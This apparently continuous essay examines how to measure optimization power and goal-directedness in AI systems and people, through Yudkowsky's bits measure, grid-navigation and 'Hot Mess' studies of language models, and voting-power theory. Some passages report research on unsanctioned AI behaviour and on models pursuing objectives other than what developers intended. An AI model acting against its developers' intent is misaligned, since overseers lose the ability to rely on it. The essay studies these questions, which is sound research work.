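Such a model can also include circumstances. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied twelve features of an AI model's environment and measured how much each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. More capable AI models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals.

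### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

A system can also fail because it has a false picture of its situation, like the cleaning robot that believes it is destroying dirt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to detect this by examining a model's internals. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move one step at a time towards a goal in square grids. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, with six densities of wall from open floor to full maze. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

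The model could see the whole grid. In trials with parts of the grid hidden, language models kept retracing their steps, and the researchers could not easily tell whether the models lacked ability or aim.

The model made more mistakes in larger and denser grids, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When it had to fetch a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

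They then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The network identified 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly. It placed the goal and the model's own position roughly where they were but often missed walls. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the reconstructed map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

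This is plausible, but the averages overstate the evidence. With any wrong map, some mistakes will match the map's optimal moves by chance, especially where several moves are optimal. On a nearly open grid, where two of the four directions are often equally good, the map accounted for 88 per cent of the mistakes. In a full maze, where only one direction is right, it accounted for 37 per cent.

In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the map did. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the model and the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but this also makes more moves count as optimal. Editing the activity of single layers did not change the model's choices, so they have not established that the map guides its moves.

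### How far an agent's actions reach

A capable system that fully pursues its goal may still change little if its actions do not reach far. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents on four scales: efficacy, autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is how far an agent can act without outside direction, goal complexity is how complicated its goals can be, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

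One might take efficacy to mean success at the agent's own goal, as in "built-in efficacy". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word differently, for the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal impact on it. Their levels run from 0 to 5 and depend on how much impact the agent can have within its environment, and on how much that environment matters to human life:

| Impact within the environment | Simulated environment | Real world, through people | Physical world, directly |
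|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Their ratings confirm that they mean effect on the world, not success at a goal. AlphaGo has superhuman skill at the board game Go but is only at level 1 because it can affect nothing but a simulated game. ChatGPT-3.5 is at level 2 because it influences the world through people who read its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools is at level 3, and a Waymo driverless car is at level 4. A driverless car that took every passenger to the wrong address would presumably stay at level 4, because its effects on traffic would be just as real.

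The scale does not isolate reach completely, since an agent's control over outcomes depends partly on its skill. The generality scale also involves success, because its levels refer to tasks that the agent can master. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard the levels as rough guides and do not combine them into one number. But multiplying would suit the basic idea better than adding, because better plans do not help an agent that cannot affect anything. In a sum, a high score for planning would make up for having no influence.

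An agent's reach depends on both its underlying model and its deployment. The same model can move up the scale when a developer gives it a web browser or connects it to other software. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the term "agent" still has no standard definition. They also treat an agent's interaction with its environment as a separate dimension from its autonomy and its goal-directed behaviour.

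### Whether aim has an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure aim objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internals. They conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

The main argument is about how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The same behaviour can fit all of these goals, and one can keep adding conditions.

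They also point out that when agents respond to each other, the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If two mice compete for the cheese, for example, the best move for each depends on what the other will do.

They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that networks do not encode goals directly.

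The problem of the two mice and the failed classifier show that measurement is difficult, but there may still be something to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard write that failing to measure something is not evidence of its absence, and that the classifier's design may be to blame. Using raw weights also makes measurement hard, because many different settings of the weights can perform the same task. The grid study instead used the model's activity while it was working. A decoder predicted the model's next move from activity recorded just after the model had reasoned, and was correct about two-thirds of the time, compared with a quarter for guessing.

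The argument about specifying goals is harder to answer. Experiments such as swapping the cheese for bread can rule out many candidate goals, but never all of them. But a measurement can depend on a choice of description without being subjective. A train passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured against the train or the ground, but everyone who makes the same choice gets the same answer. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on the choice of variables. Some choices are useless. If the variables are a system's own actions, every deterministic system counts as perfectly goal-directed, much as every brick has a behavioural objective.

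The best evidence against Rajcic and Søgaard is that some of these measurements carry over to new tasks. If goal-directedness depended only on the observer, it would be surprising for the models to rank similarly at measuring blocks, planning towers and building them. The evidence is still thin, because all these tasks took place in one simulated world. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing goal-directedness as a robust trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can have practical value if researchers are open about the assumptions and use the measures in appropriate settings.

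Their doubts matter most when nobody has specified the goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and they note that developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short and finish on time. A model that measures each block only once may be putting little effort into building a tall tower, or it may be fully committed to finishing quickly, and it would get the same score either way.

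## Whether something can optimize and still fail

If a model builds a short tower, it may have made little effort, or it may have worked hard at something other than height. Success-based definitions avoid this question by counting only the result, but the results are strange for people who succeed by luck, who fail because of a mistake, or whose success would have happened anyway.

### Winning the lottery

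The American lottery Powerball has 292 million possible combinations, according to the mathematician Lew Lefton in Georgia Tech's *The Astronomical Odds* (2016). If someone wins the jackpot with one ticket, and the baseline is a ticket chosen at random, Yudkowsky's formula gives a score of $\log_2 292{,}000{,}000$, or about 28 bits. If the baseline is instead buying no ticket, the win had probability zero and the score is infinite.

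Some people have won a lottery by planning. Scientific American's *Should You Spend $2 to Win $1.7 Billion?* describes a consortium of 2,500 people who tried to buy every combination in a smaller lottery, where a single ticket had one chance in seven million. They ran out of time after five million tickets, but one won. The formula gives their win just under 23 bits when measured against one random ticket, so they score lower than the person who won the larger lottery with a single lucky ticket.

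Under the other positions, the lone winner gets no credit for the draw. Flint would find no tendency towards the jackpot, since almost every rerun ends without it. Hubinger and colleagues look at whether the buyer searched for a good way to spend the money, which the draw cannot change. Everitt and colleagues' measure is undefined here, because no way of picking numbers does better than picking at random.

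The usual repair is to score the action instead of the outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action $a$ as the average number of bits over everything that might follow from it:

$$\mathrm{OP}(a)=\sum_x p_a(x)\,\mathrm{OP}(x)$$

Here $p_a(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ after action $a$. One Powerball ticket now scores about a ten-millionth of a bit. The consortium had a five-in-seven chance of scoring 22.7 bits, so it scores about 16 bits.

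This puts the two in the right order, but it does not bring chance to zero. Take eight equally likely states again, and let a process choose among them blindly. If $m$ states are at least as good as the one it reaches, it scores $\log_2(8/m)$, or $3-\log_2 m$. Each $m$ from 1 to 8 is equally likely, so the average is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{m=1}^{8}(3-\log_2 m)=3-\frac{\log_2(8!)}{8}\approx 1.09 \text{ bits}.$$

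A random choice can average more than one bit because lucky outcomes raise the score and no outcome can make it negative. The average depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. It is half a bit with two equally likely states and approaches 1.44 bits as the number of states grows.

One could subtract the chance score, but then a process that always reaches state 4 would have a negative score, because it starts with exactly 1 bit, slightly less than blind choice gets on average. Yet if each state's value is its number, the process gets 4, while blind choice averages 3.5.

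*Optimisation Measures* proves that this sort of trouble is hard to avoid. It lists conditions that a good measure should meet, including that the score should be zero when expected value does not change, rise whenever expected value rises, and be an average of scores for single outcomes. Any measure that meets all the conditions is expected value itself, on some fixed scale. Yudkowsky's measure, averaged in the usual way, fails the first two.

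The same post presents an alternative from Scott Garrabrant that meets the first two conditions but gives up the third. It measures the smallest shift in the baseline distribution that would give an expected value at least as high as the optimizer's. The size of the shift is given in bits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions. Blind choice now scores 0. Reaching state 4 every time scores 0.03 bits, state 6 about 1 bit and state 7 the full 3. However, the score applies to a whole distribution of results and cannot be divided among them, so a particular win cannot be assigned a number of bits. The measure also requires a value for each outcome, whereas Yudkowsky's requires only a ranking.

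Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests that an observer could rate a plan by how improbably high its expected value is among all possible plans, if the observer knows the plan's consequences and how much each is worth. All ways of filling in a lottery ticket have the same expected value (setting aside the risk of sharing the prize), so the winner would score nothing for picking the winning numbers.

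An observer who sees only results has to estimate the probabilities from them, and luck can make a system look stronger or weaker than it is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a machine that reaches the second-best state twice and the best state once. In the long run it might reach the best state 9,999 times in 10,000, in which case these three results understate its power.

### A button that destroys paintings

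A commenter discussing Filan's post *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* invented the case of Alice, who has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have told her that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, and they have given her every proof she could ask for. This is a hoax, and the button actually destroys paintings. Alice loves paintings, so she presses it regularly.

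Alice's failure isn't due to luck, so averaging over repeated presses will not help her. She scores no bits if the ranking puts more paintings above fewer. An observer who inferred her aim from her results would conclude that she is trying to destroy paintings and does so very reliably. Flint's definition gives the same result, since the room and the paintings together tend towards a world with fewer paintings. Hubinger and colleagues could treat her like their cleaning robot, as an optimizer with a false belief, if she chooses by comparing what she expects from pressing and not pressing.

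The separate-factors view can go either way. Suppose Alice has ten chances to press, and each press destroys one painting. Pressing at random would cost five paintings on average, and Alice, who presses every time, destroys ten. On the formula of Everitt and colleagues, her score depends on what she could have attained. She was physically able to leave the button alone and lose nothing, which gives

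$$\frac{-10-(-5)}{0-(-5)}=-1.$$

But someone doing their best with Alice's evidence would also have pressed ten times. If that is the attainable result, her score is $(-10+5)/(-10+5)=1$, and she is fully goal-directed. With MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the observer faces the same choice in another form and has to decide whether the variables include what Alice has been told.

The commenter proposes fixing this by judging Alice across all the worlds she might be in, given her evidence. In most worlds where someone receives exhaustive proof that a button makes paintings, the button does make them. If hoaxers run one such room in a hundred, and each press destroys one painting in their rooms and makes one in the others, a press adds 0.98 paintings on average. By this measure, Alice is good at making paintings but unlucky to be in a hoaxers' room.

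The one in a hundred comes from a *prior*, a set of probabilities that someone holds before seeing the evidence. The observer could judge everybody by one prior, but then anyone with a different prior would look silly. Suppose Alice's neighbour also loves paintings and has seen the same proofs, but never touches the button because he thinks such demonstrations are nearly always tricks. If the observer's prior treats demonstrations as trustworthy, the neighbour will appear indifferent to paintings or bad at getting them.

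The alternative is to judge each person by their own prior. That is fairer to the neighbour, but it requires finding out what his prior is and in what terms he thinks about the world. The commenter regards this as the core problem. Watching whether the neighbour presses is not enough to solve it, because an observer who is free to attribute any beliefs and aims to someone can explain any behaviour. For example, someone who burns paintings may hate them, or may love them and believe that ashes turn into paintings.

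### A master behind the player

Filan's post borrows from Frankfurt cases, thought experiments about moral responsibility. In a typical one, a woman decides to shoot a man and does so. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. The chip never activates. She seems responsible for the killing, although she could not have avoided it.

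In Filan's version, a Go player imagines what would follow from various moves and chooses those that make winning more likely. Unknown to the player, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if they play really badly, die or vanish. Suppose the player has a 60 per cent chance of winning and Shin has a 99 per cent chance. Removing the player would then make a win more likely. Filan had already used the bottle cap to criticize definitions that compare what happens with what would have happened without the system. Under those definitions, the player is not optimizing to win.

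Yudkowsky's formula gives no negative scores, but its result is close to this verdict if the baseline includes Shin. A win with a baseline probability of 99 per cent scores about 0.01 bits. Without Shin, a player who moved at random might have a one in a million chance of winning, and the same win would score about 20 bits. Hubinger and colleagues would call the player an optimizer in both cases, because the player searches through possible moves in the same way with or without Shin.

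Filan thinks that *The ground of optimization* also gives the right answer, at least against a weaker opponent, but this is only half true. The player, Shin, the opponent and the board together do tend towards a win, and Shin's presence makes this more robust, since the player could faint without changing the result. But Flint's definition does not identify the player as the part that is optimizing. It would describe the system in much the same way if the player were asleep and Shin were making the moves.

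The commenter who invented Alice replied to Filan that failing to let Shin play is a shortcoming if the player only wants their side to win. But most players, the commenter said, want something else, such as winning unaided or having fun, and may be pursuing that very effectively. This reply fits many real games of Go, but not a player who needs their side to win, say to collect a team prize, and who would give up the seat if they knew who was behind them. Like Alice, that player is trying to win and is mistaken about the room. Telling players about Shin would reveal which type each one is, but until then their moves look the same.

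### Weak pursuit of one goal or strong pursuit of another

The reply counts the player as successful by changing the goal, and any failure can be reinterpreted this way. A chess player who loses may have wanted to lose, and the mouse that searches a maze with no cheese in it may have wanted to explore. The commenter recognized that this could become absurd, with everyone treated as optimizing for whatever they happen to do, and wanted to allow only simple goals. Even with that restriction, a low score for one goal could mean either that the system pursues that goal weakly or incompetently, or that it pursues a different one well.

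*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent is succeeding or failing at getting what it wants. The paper treats an agent as a combination of a reward function, which states what it wants, and a planning algorithm, which turns wants into actions. Many combinations produce the same behaviour. An agent that wants paintings and always chooses the best way to get them acts exactly like one that hates paintings and always chooses the worst way to avoid them. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, since the two act alike in all of them.

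Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simple explanations is not enough either, because it cannot distinguish the true combination from others that would be badly wrong guides to what the agent wants. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about how agents of this kind tend to go wrong, or about what they tend to want, and that these cannot all come from observation. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. Nobody watching Mr. G lose to Kasparov seriously considers that he wanted to lose, because people know what grandmasters are like. They have much less background knowledge of this kind about an unfamiliar machine.

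### Systematic and random errors

One might at least look at the pattern of a machine's failures. A system that keeps ending up at the same wrong result seems more likely to be aiming at it than one that ends up somewhere different every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this in language models. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

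$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 8 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

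The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questionnaires about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

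The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They interpret this as the networks learning the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

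Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They did this work in the summer of 2025, on models now long out of date, but the larger difficulty is interpreting the two kinds of error.

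*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a rock would count as perfectly coherent, and so would a broken model that gives the same answer to everything. The small networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, and nobody would say they had a different goal. It also points out that a nearly perfect model could have very high error-incoherence if its few remaining errors were random. In a reply, the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications for alignment. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for their measure.

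The finding about length also has a rival explanation. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long argument may be able to make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one. Errors would then scatter more after long reasoning because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

Bias does not reveal an aim, since Alice's errors are all systematic but come from a false belief. Variance is better evidence, because a system steadily steering towards one particular wrong answer would not keep giving different ones. But a system whose answers vary might still have a goal that they all serve equally well. For example, a student who wants to leave an exam early might tick one of four boxes at random. On average, a quarter of her ticks go in each box, whereas all of them should go in the right one. With squared error, one of the versions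 that Hägele and colleagues tried, her squared bias is $(3/4)^2+3\times(1/4)^2=3/4$ and her variance is also $3/4$, so her error-incoherence is one half. A student who wants full marks but knows nothing and guesses gets the same figures.

Measuring bias also requires a right answer. The open-ended safety questions had none, so the researchers could report only how much the answers varied. Even when there is a target, it may be the wrong one. Hägele and colleagues therefore divide bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers intended. They think the second was negligible in their tasks. If it were significant, they would expect it to dominate in very capable models as the other errors shrank. Such a model would do very well on its training objective but fail to do what its developers intended.

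### Which cases to count

Averaging over repeated attempts helps only a system that sometimes succeeds. *Focus*, an essay on goal-directedness, gives the example of AlphaGo playing against AlphaZero, a strictly better Go program. AlphaGo would lose consistently, so its expected score for winning would stay close to zero however many games they played. Yet it would seem perverse to say that AlphaGo had stopped playing to win. Giving it credit requires averaging over opponents as well, and its score then depends on how many of them are AlphaZero and how many are amateurs.

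The late commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* faced the same question when considering a human life. Someone might have moved the world by a trillion bits, but would average only a million if the universe ran again from their birth with "some things that seem irrelevant" changed. This comparison requires deciding what is irrelevant. A different winning lottery number probably is, but a different school or century might not be. Flint's definition also requires a choice, because it considers many starting points and someone has to decide which ones belong in the basin. The square-root program passed or failed depending on which guesses the basin included. Judging Alice from her own point of view likewise requires a list of the worlds she could be in and a probability for each.

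Measuring success across every possible case still requires choosing how much each case counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average success across all environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. Which environments count as simple depends on the abstract computer that runs the simulations. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of computer. He also proved a "no free lunch" result for a version with finite machines. Such results show that no method does better on average than any other when all problems count equally. A measure of success can therefore rank systems only if it gives some cases more weight than others.

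Definitions based on internal process avoid this problem, since a search that fails every time is still a search. But they require someone to recognize the search inside the system, which is often impossible at present. A defender of success-based definitions can also accept that a system that tries and fails has not optimized, and reject attempts to repair the definition. One researcher, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, argued that defining "trying" would take so much extra machinery that the result would be a different concept from optimization. On that view, it is not paradoxical to say that Mr. G tried hard to beat Kasparov but did not optimize for a win.

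## How much of the success belongs to the circumstances

Mr. G lost to Kasparov but would have beaten almost anyone else, so a score based on his result depends on his opponent. Money, tools and location affect results too. When Yudkowsky published the bits formula in *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson commented that it was not yet clear what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also allow people to achieve goals that were unlikely beforehand.

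### Wealth, kings and peasants

Another commenter suggested that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, since people can buy a phone that engineers designed instead of designing one themselves. But this rather supports Hanson, because the measure credits the buyer with bits of optimization that the engineers did. The suggestion also doesn't cover wealth that nobody designed, such as oil under a farm.

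Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits, and the next day he proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used. The summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* adds that one could instead divide by the earlier optimization that went into the system. A later critic objected that dividing by resources would rate people as stupider after they received a gift of money. Someone answered that only the resources needed for the task count, so a person who can solve a problem for five dollars can still do so after receiving a million. That answer seems right, but it only corrects the measure of intelligence, and optimization power itself still rises with wealth.

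In 2012, Stuart Armstrong wrote that, on Yudkowsky's measure, an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and a naive search program running across the whole internet has more than a much better program on Colossus, a code-breaking computer from the Second World War. Armstrong did not see this as a drawback, because we want to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it could be in other circumstances.

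Kings can score lower than their subjects on some goals. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* gives the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, the same year a dairy farmer successfully immunized his wife and children with cowpox. The king could have paid for any treatment, but he could not tell which one worked. If the goal is to keep smallpox out of the family, the farmer scores higher. His circumstances helped him too, since he worked with cows.

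Armstrong found one result awkward. A system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet has more optimization power than an identical system that wants to compose one in the Andromeda galaxy, although the second is plausibly more dangerous. This confused one reader, who thought that a sonnet in Andromeda was a smaller target and should therefore take more optimization power to hit. The reader was right that the second system would score more if it reached Andromeda, but it probably won't, so it scores less, as Armstrong said.

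Another reader replied that a useful concept of optimization power should exclude properties of the rest of the environment. This reader agreed that the dangerous optimizers are the ones with actual power, but thought it clearer to describe a system's power separately and then say in which environments it would be dangerous. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes two definitions of intelligence that try to remove the effect of circumstances. Legg and Hutter's refers to achieving goals in a wide range of environments, so performance in a single environment doesn't determine the score. Ray Kurzweil's refers to the optimal use of limited resources, so having more resources is not enough.

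The choice between actual and potential power matters a great deal for software because people can easily move it between computers. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion from 2012, one participant argued that a score belongs to a particular system, including its code, hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm alone. An exhaustive search gets one score after ten minutes, another after ten years, and zero if someone is going to smash the machine before it produces anything. A program's score on one computer is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a faster one, or with rivals trying to stop it.

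### A taco in the desert

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert. If someone wants a taco just as much in both places, their optimization power can depend largely on where they are.

Using a different baseline for each place only partly fixes this. Suppose that someone who made no effort would come across a taco on one day in four in Berkeley and on one day in a million in the desert. A taco then scores 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 bits in the desert. But people who look for tacos also succeed less often in the desert. If someone finds one on 99 per cent of days in Berkeley and on one day in a thousand in the desert, their average score is about 2 bits in Berkeley and 0.02 bits in the desert, so the same person still scores lower in the desert by a factor of about a hundred. With a single baseline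 of one in a thousand for both places, the averages would be about 10 bits and 0.01 bits, a factor of about a thousand.

The score also depends on what the person wants. The commenter imagined two buttons next to each other, one that produces a taco and one that produces the best possible world by the standards of whoever presses it. Pressing the second scores vastly more bits, although it is no harder. The commenter also hesitated to attribute a lot of optimization power to someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home all the time.

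*Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, a paper in political philosophy, fits this last intuition by defining the core of an agent's power as the capacity to obtain what the agent might want. The contented viewer has everything they do want, but may be unable to get most other things. Under this definition, having modest wishes no longer makes an agent count as more powerful, but someone still has to decide which possible wishes count and how much.

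The commenter concluded that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". Estimating how unlikely a taco is in the desert requires already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal.

### Counting the outcomes

If nobody knows the baseline probabilities, one can list the possible outcomes and treat them as equally likely, but the score then depends on what the list includes. Suppose a program has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers lower numbers. If the printer allows up to ten digits, there are $10^{10}$ possible numbers, so a program that prints 0 scores $\log_2 10^{10}$, or about 33 bits. If the printer allows up to twenty digits, the same output scores about 66 bits, because the list now includes more outcomes that are worse than 0.

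Adam Gleave pointed out a similar weakness in Flint's comparison of the basin with the target. A process that ends in state 7 from any of eight states scores 3 bits. If we add ten unrelated lamps that switch themselves off at every step, the score rises to 13 bits. Each lamp can start on or off, so there are $8\times 2^{10}=8{,}192$ starting states, but there is still only one final state. If the lamps simply stayed as they were, the number of final states would also grow by a factor of 1,024, and the score would remain at 3 bits.

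The 2022 post *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* replies to Gleave that the states are those some observer considers possible, and that adding dummy dimensions to an observer's picture of the world looks unmotivated. This deals with deliberate padding, but two observers can have good reasons for using different lists of possible states. An electrician who looks after the lamps would include them and get 13 bits, while a colleague who ignores them would get 3. The post accepts that scores depend on the observer. It treats probability and possibility as relative to someone's view of the world, and notes that sets of states have no single natural measure of size.

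### A world without the optimizer

Extra digits would not matter if one could compare the result with what the printer would have done without the program. If it would have printed nothing, nobody needs to count the numbers it could have printed. But this comparison requires imagining a world that lacks the optimizer and is otherwise the same, and Armstrong argued that it is unclear what "the same" means.

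A complete description of a final state includes whether the optimizer exists in it. The eight states that would be equally likely without the optimizer are therefore states of a world that doesn't contain it, while the state it reaches belongs to a world that does. To compare them, we have to match each world without the optimizer to one that differs only in containing it. Some of these matching worlds are impossible, because the optimizer would have prevented them. Armstrong thought the comparison would need a coarser description of the world that leaves out the details that cause this problem.

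The choice of details can change the answer completely, as it did for the Go player with Shin Jinseo standing behind them. If we imagine a kingdom without its king, the throne might be empty, or the king's cleverer brother might hold it.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, found a related problem in Yudkowsky's example of the drive to the airport. A natural baseline is that the friend turns at random at each junction. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route leads to the airport, random turning has a 1 in 59,049 chance of success, so arriving scores 15.8 bits. But Yudkowsky does not believe that the friend turns at random. He expects to arrive whichever route the friend takes. If he puts the chance of arriving at 99 per cent and uses that as the baseline, arriving scores about 0.01 bits.

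To get the larger figure, he has to forget that the friend is heading for the airport while keeping the rest of his beliefs, including that the friend can drive. If he also forgot that the friend can drive, he would expect the car to hit something, and the score for arriving would be even higher. Demski suspected that any algorithm for this kind of selective forgetting would have to contain an "agency detector", since one has to identify the agent before forgetting it. If so, the measure can't be used to find agents, only to confirm that something is one.

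In the discussion of *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization*, one of the writers agreed that it can be hard to say what the probabilities would be without the agent. The writer thought it was easier when an observer is unsure whether an agent is present, because the observer then already has expectations for the case where there is none. This helps with Yudkowsky's alien power cables, since we have some idea of what is in space when nobody has built anything there, but not with the passenger, who knows that the friend is driving.

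Flint's definition does not require removing the agent, which is there throughout, but the whole system then gets the credit.

### Measuring power against opposition

Some proposals replace the missing baseline with an opponent. Armstrong suggested measuring a system's optimization power when humans want to stop it from achieving its goals. A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power* proposed putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which one is left at the end, or whose goal the room ends up meeting. This test doesn't require imagining a world without optimizers, because it compares the competitors with each other.

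The commenter noted that this makes sense only if the ranking is robust, meaning that an optimizer with a much higher rank almost always wins. But A might usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A, in which case no single number can represent their power. The result also depends on the room. The idiot king will defeat the peasant in a throne room full of guards, but might not in an empty barn. So a contest doesn't separate power from circumstances unless the organizers control what each contestant brings. A contest also tells us little about goals that nobody opposes, such as solving a puzzle, and the commenter doubted that it would be useful for optimizers working alone.

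Armstrong saw a different problem. A very powerful system with nearly unachievable goals would still get a low score. Armstrong thought the difference between the scores with and without opposition might be a better measure. But that difference is 1 bit both for a system that scores 20 bits unopposed and 19 opposed, and for one that scores 1 bit unopposed and none opposed. Opposition barely affects the first system, while the second achieves little even without it, so one has to know both scores to tell them apart.

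### Luck and decisiveness

Political theorists had been working on a similar problem for decades. In a 1980 article, Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain in *Power and Luck* that Barry treated success as the sum of luck and decisiveness. Luck is the probability that people get what they want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability increases if they try. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often, but this makes it luckier rather than more powerful.

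Voting gives an exact example. Suppose three people decide by majority whether to accept proposals, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. The table shows what happens to one of them, Vera, in four equally likely cases.

| Votes of the other two | Result if Vera votes yes | Result if Vera votes no | Is Vera decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Accepted | Accepted | No |
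| Yes, no | Accepted | Rejected | Yes |
| No, yes | Accepted | Rejected | Yes |
| No, no | Rejected | Rejected | No |

Vera is decisive half the time, when the other two disagree, and then she always gets her way. In the other half, her vote makes no difference, but she happens to agree with the other two in half of those cases. This gives

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{3}{4}}_{\text{success}}=\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}}_{\text{decisiveness}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{4}}_{\text{luck}}.$$

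*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) states that the equation holds for any voting rule and any probabilities of the votes. It defines luck as getting the result one voted for without being decisive, and suggests "irrelevance" might be a better name.

This definition differs slightly from Barry's, which requires us to say what Vera does when she isn't trying. If she tosses a coin to decide how to vote, she still gets the result she wants half the time, so trying adds only a quarter to her chance of success. To get the figures in the equation, we have to compare voting for what she wants with voting against it, which would get her the result she wants a quarter of the time. The baseline problem therefore arises even here, but it is much easier to handle because we can list the alternatives and calculate her chance of success under each.

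Now suppose the other two always vote the same way as Vera. She always gets her way but is never decisive, so her success is entirely luck. If the other two instead always vote against each other, she still always gets her way, but she is decisive every time. Her record of results is the same in both cases, so someone who looked only at that record could not tell whether her vote had ever mattered.

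Some writers on voting nevertheless treated success and decisiveness as virtually identical. They relied on the fact that, when all combinations of votes are equally likely, twice the probability of success equals one plus the probability of being decisive. For Vera, $2\times 3/4=1+1/2$. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this formula holds for every voting rule only if all combinations are equally likely. If Vera's two colleagues always agree with her, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.

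A voting rule can also make some wishes easier to fulfil than others. Suppose that a proposal passes only if all three people vote yes, and each is again equally likely to vote either way. Someone who votes no always gets their way, while someone who votes yes does so only a quarter of the time. Both are decisive a quarter of the time, so people who want things to stay as they are succeed more often without having more influence.

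Barry held that people have more power the more opposition they can overcome, whether or not they ever face it. He did not equate power with decisiveness in a single situation, since that depends on how other people happen to vote. The political scientist Keith Dowding later defined power by considering all the preferences that others could have while everything else stays the same. Vera's luck and decisiveness change when her colleagues change their minds, but by this definition her power does not, because the rule still gives her one vote out of three.

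### Power at rest

In *Nobody to shoot*, Hayward and Lukes (2008) credit the philosopher Peter Morriss with asking why we need concepts of power at all, an important question that others had neglected. Morriss warned against equating power with its exercise. A king who sleeps all afternoon is as powerful as he was in the morning, but the bits formula doesn't count the orders he could have given.

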